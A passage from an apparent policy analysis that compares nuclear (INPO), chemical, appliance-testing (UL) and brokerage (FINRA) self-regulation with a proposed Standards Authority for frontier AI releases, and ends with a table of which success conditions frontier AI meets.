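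Poor grades can also cost an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the responsible operator's basic insurance covers, every reactor's owner must help pay the rest, up to a limit that now exceeds $100 million per reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant backs up INPO's influence over its members. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees described the commission as the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could be polite to a reluctant member because both knew that it could go to the commission.

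INPO could also report a company's managers to its board of directors. In 1987, the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the company's most senior executives soon left. The board committees in the White House Accord could receive similar reports.

Safety improved considerably. Emergency shutdowns, in which a reactor stops automatically because something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. Rees gave INPO much of the credit, but it is hard to say how much it deserves. The commission wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. In this respect, the evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed.

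The chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, so fear of one another's accidents can't fully explain the difference. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by improving public opinion of the industry without reducing its pollution. Nuclear operators had less room to do this, because publicity would not have saved them after a second meltdown. They also had a regulator that could act on what their inspectors found.

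Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But a company can benefit from a rival's accident. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic's competitors could go on selling their models, including to Anthropic's customers. A much worse accident might lead governments to restrict every developer, which gives executives who expect such restrictions a reason to care about a rival's safeguards. They would have a stronger reason if, like nuclear operators, they had to help pay for the damage.

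INPO had another advantage that AI developers lack. In its early years, most nuclear operators were local monopolies with state-controlled prices. If a plant closed for a month for repairs, its owner lost money, but its customers couldn't switch to another electricity company. In the payoff condition, *dV* was close to zero, while *qL*, the expected penalty, included the possible loss of the whole business.

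### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories, now usually known as UL, began because insurers feared electrical fires. In 1893 they sent the engineer William Merrill to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory with their financial support. Insurers had good reason to pay for it, because they had to compensate owners when faulty wiring burned down a building.

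Even earlier, after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association that combined inspection with insurance, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices.

UL comes closer than the other schemes to certifying a product before its release. A manufacturer sends UL a product, such as a toaster, and UL tests whether it overheats or gives electric shocks. If it passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on it. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the toasters being made there match the one UL tested, and UL can withdraw the mark if they don't.

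No general federal law requires household appliances to be certified by UL or a competing laboratory, but manufacturers may find it hard to do without certification because many large retailers insist on it. Local electrical codes also require it for much of the equipment in buildings, and federal workplace rules require it for many products that employees use.

Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, the same arrangement that inflated credit ratings. UL has survived this conflict of interest for more than a century, probably in part because it has thousands of clients and doesn't depend on any one of them. Its engineers also have an easier decision than auditors of frontier models, because they can measure a toaster's temperature and compare it with a published limit.

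Fires caused by electrical products would surely have been more common without testing, but UL's own contribution is difficult to measure. Wiring, building codes and smoke alarms improved over the same period, and researchers can't compare today's homes with otherwise identical ones that have only untested appliances. UL's long survival shows that certification can become a normal condition of selling a product, but it is weaker evidence of how many accidents certification prevents.

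Two features of the appliance market helped UL certification succeed. A faulty toaster usually harms its buyer or damages an insured building, so customers and insurers both want it tested. Manufacturers can also sell the same design for years, so a few weeks of testing is a short delay by comparison. The frontier model Calder-4, however, could endanger people other than its buyers and would soon face newer rivals. UL's methods would suit an AI product that stays the same and mostly endangers its owner, such as a household robot, better than they suit a frontier model.

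### FINRA with and without the law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for both Hassabis's proposal and the planned Standards Authority. It is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, tests their staff and punishes misconduct. Fees from member firms provide much of its income. Federal law gives FINRA most of its power, so it is not simply an industry regulating itself.

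A brokerage firm that deals with the public must generally belong to FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels or a broker that it bars can't simply continue in that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

That oversight mattered in 1996, when the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. Many of these dealers had avoided quoting shares at certain price steps, which kept their profit on each trade high. The association owned Nasdaq and had let the dealers gain too much influence over how it regulated the market. It agreed to spend an additional $100 million on enforcement over five years. Without an outside agency, investors would have had to rely on the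 association to discover its own failure.

FINRA's history also includes a long period of formally voluntary membership. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938 but didn't make firms join one until 1983. The 1938 law instead let members refuse to give non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out would have had trouble competing. AI developers could copy this if, for example, cloud companies offered better terms to those that accepted audits. But Congress had expressly permitted the brokers' arrangement, and the same agreement among AI companies might violate antitrust law.

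Suppose the Standards Authority finds Calder-4 unsafe and tells Calder to delay its release. If the Authority had FINRA's legal powers, it could expel Calder, which would bar the company from selling the model. Calder could appeal to a federal agency, which could also intervene if the Authority had been too lenient. If the Authority lacked those powers, Calder could resign and release the model the same day.

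Some useful parts of the analogy would remain, because the Authority could still employ experts, write common rules, examine its members and tell the public who had left. It could also impose fines by contract. If each member deposited $1 billion when it joined and forfeited it for leaving or releasing a model against the Authority's advice, *qL* would rise without any new law. The deposit would be more than the milder estimate for a month's delay at Anthropic, $0.7 billion, but much less than the extreme one. Developers would have to agree to the deposit, though, and those that expected to break the rules would be the least willing.

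Federal oversight would be harder to replace. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would restore part of the SEC's role, but developers could still decline an audit.

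Even a perfect copy of FINRA might not control AI releases. FINRA mainly regulates firms and the people who work for them, and doesn't certify that an investment is safe before a broker sells it. The closest it comes is reviewing many public share offerings, which a brokerage can't take part in until FINRA has raised no objection to the terms. That review checks whether the brokers' pay and conditions are fair, not whether the company is worth investing in. The Standards Authority would therefore have to add the judgment that matters most for AI, which is whether a model is safe to release.

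### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

According to the Tuck School of Business, King says effective programmes share several features, including pressure from regulators or outside groups, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The schemes above suggest a similar list, but they also suggest that a company must not lose too much business by waiting for its certificate. Responsible Care and ISO 14001 provide little evidence on this last point, because neither normally delayed the sale of a product.

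These are only six schemes, and the conditions tend to occur together. INPO met all five conditions in the table, so we can't infer from its success which ones were necessary. ISO 14001 seems to have helped despite its weak sanctions, perhaps because environmental inspectors imposed stronger ones. Responsible Care added outside inspectors but still showed no clear improvement in emissions, which suggests that inspection must be backed by a demanding standard or a penalty to be effective.

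| Condition | Where it held | Where it was weak or missing | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for breaking the standard | INPO, UL and FINRA | Responsible Care, TRUSTe and ISO 14001 | **No.** The Accord has no penalties, and the Standards Authority's powers are undecided |
| Outside inspection | INPO, UL, FINRA and most ISO 14001 certificates; Responsible Care from 2005 | TRUSTe; Responsible Care in the 1990s | **Partly.** Outsiders test some models and work inside some companies, but developers control their access |
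| A buyer or insurer who insists | UL; INPO, through its members' insurer; ISO 14001, for some suppliers | Responsible Care and TRUSTe | **Mostly no.** Some buyers and insurers want certificates for AI agents, but not for the release of a frontier model |
| A regulator in reserve | INPO and FINRA; ISO 14001, through environmental inspectors; UL, through codes and workplace rules | TRUSTe, for most of its history; Responsible Care, whose association did not enforce the code through regulators | **Partly.** The government suspended Fable 5, but no certifier can call on it to enforce a published standard |
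| Low gains from being first | INPO, because of local monopolies; UL, for products that sell for years | Not tested by the other schemes | **No.** Leads last months, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old |
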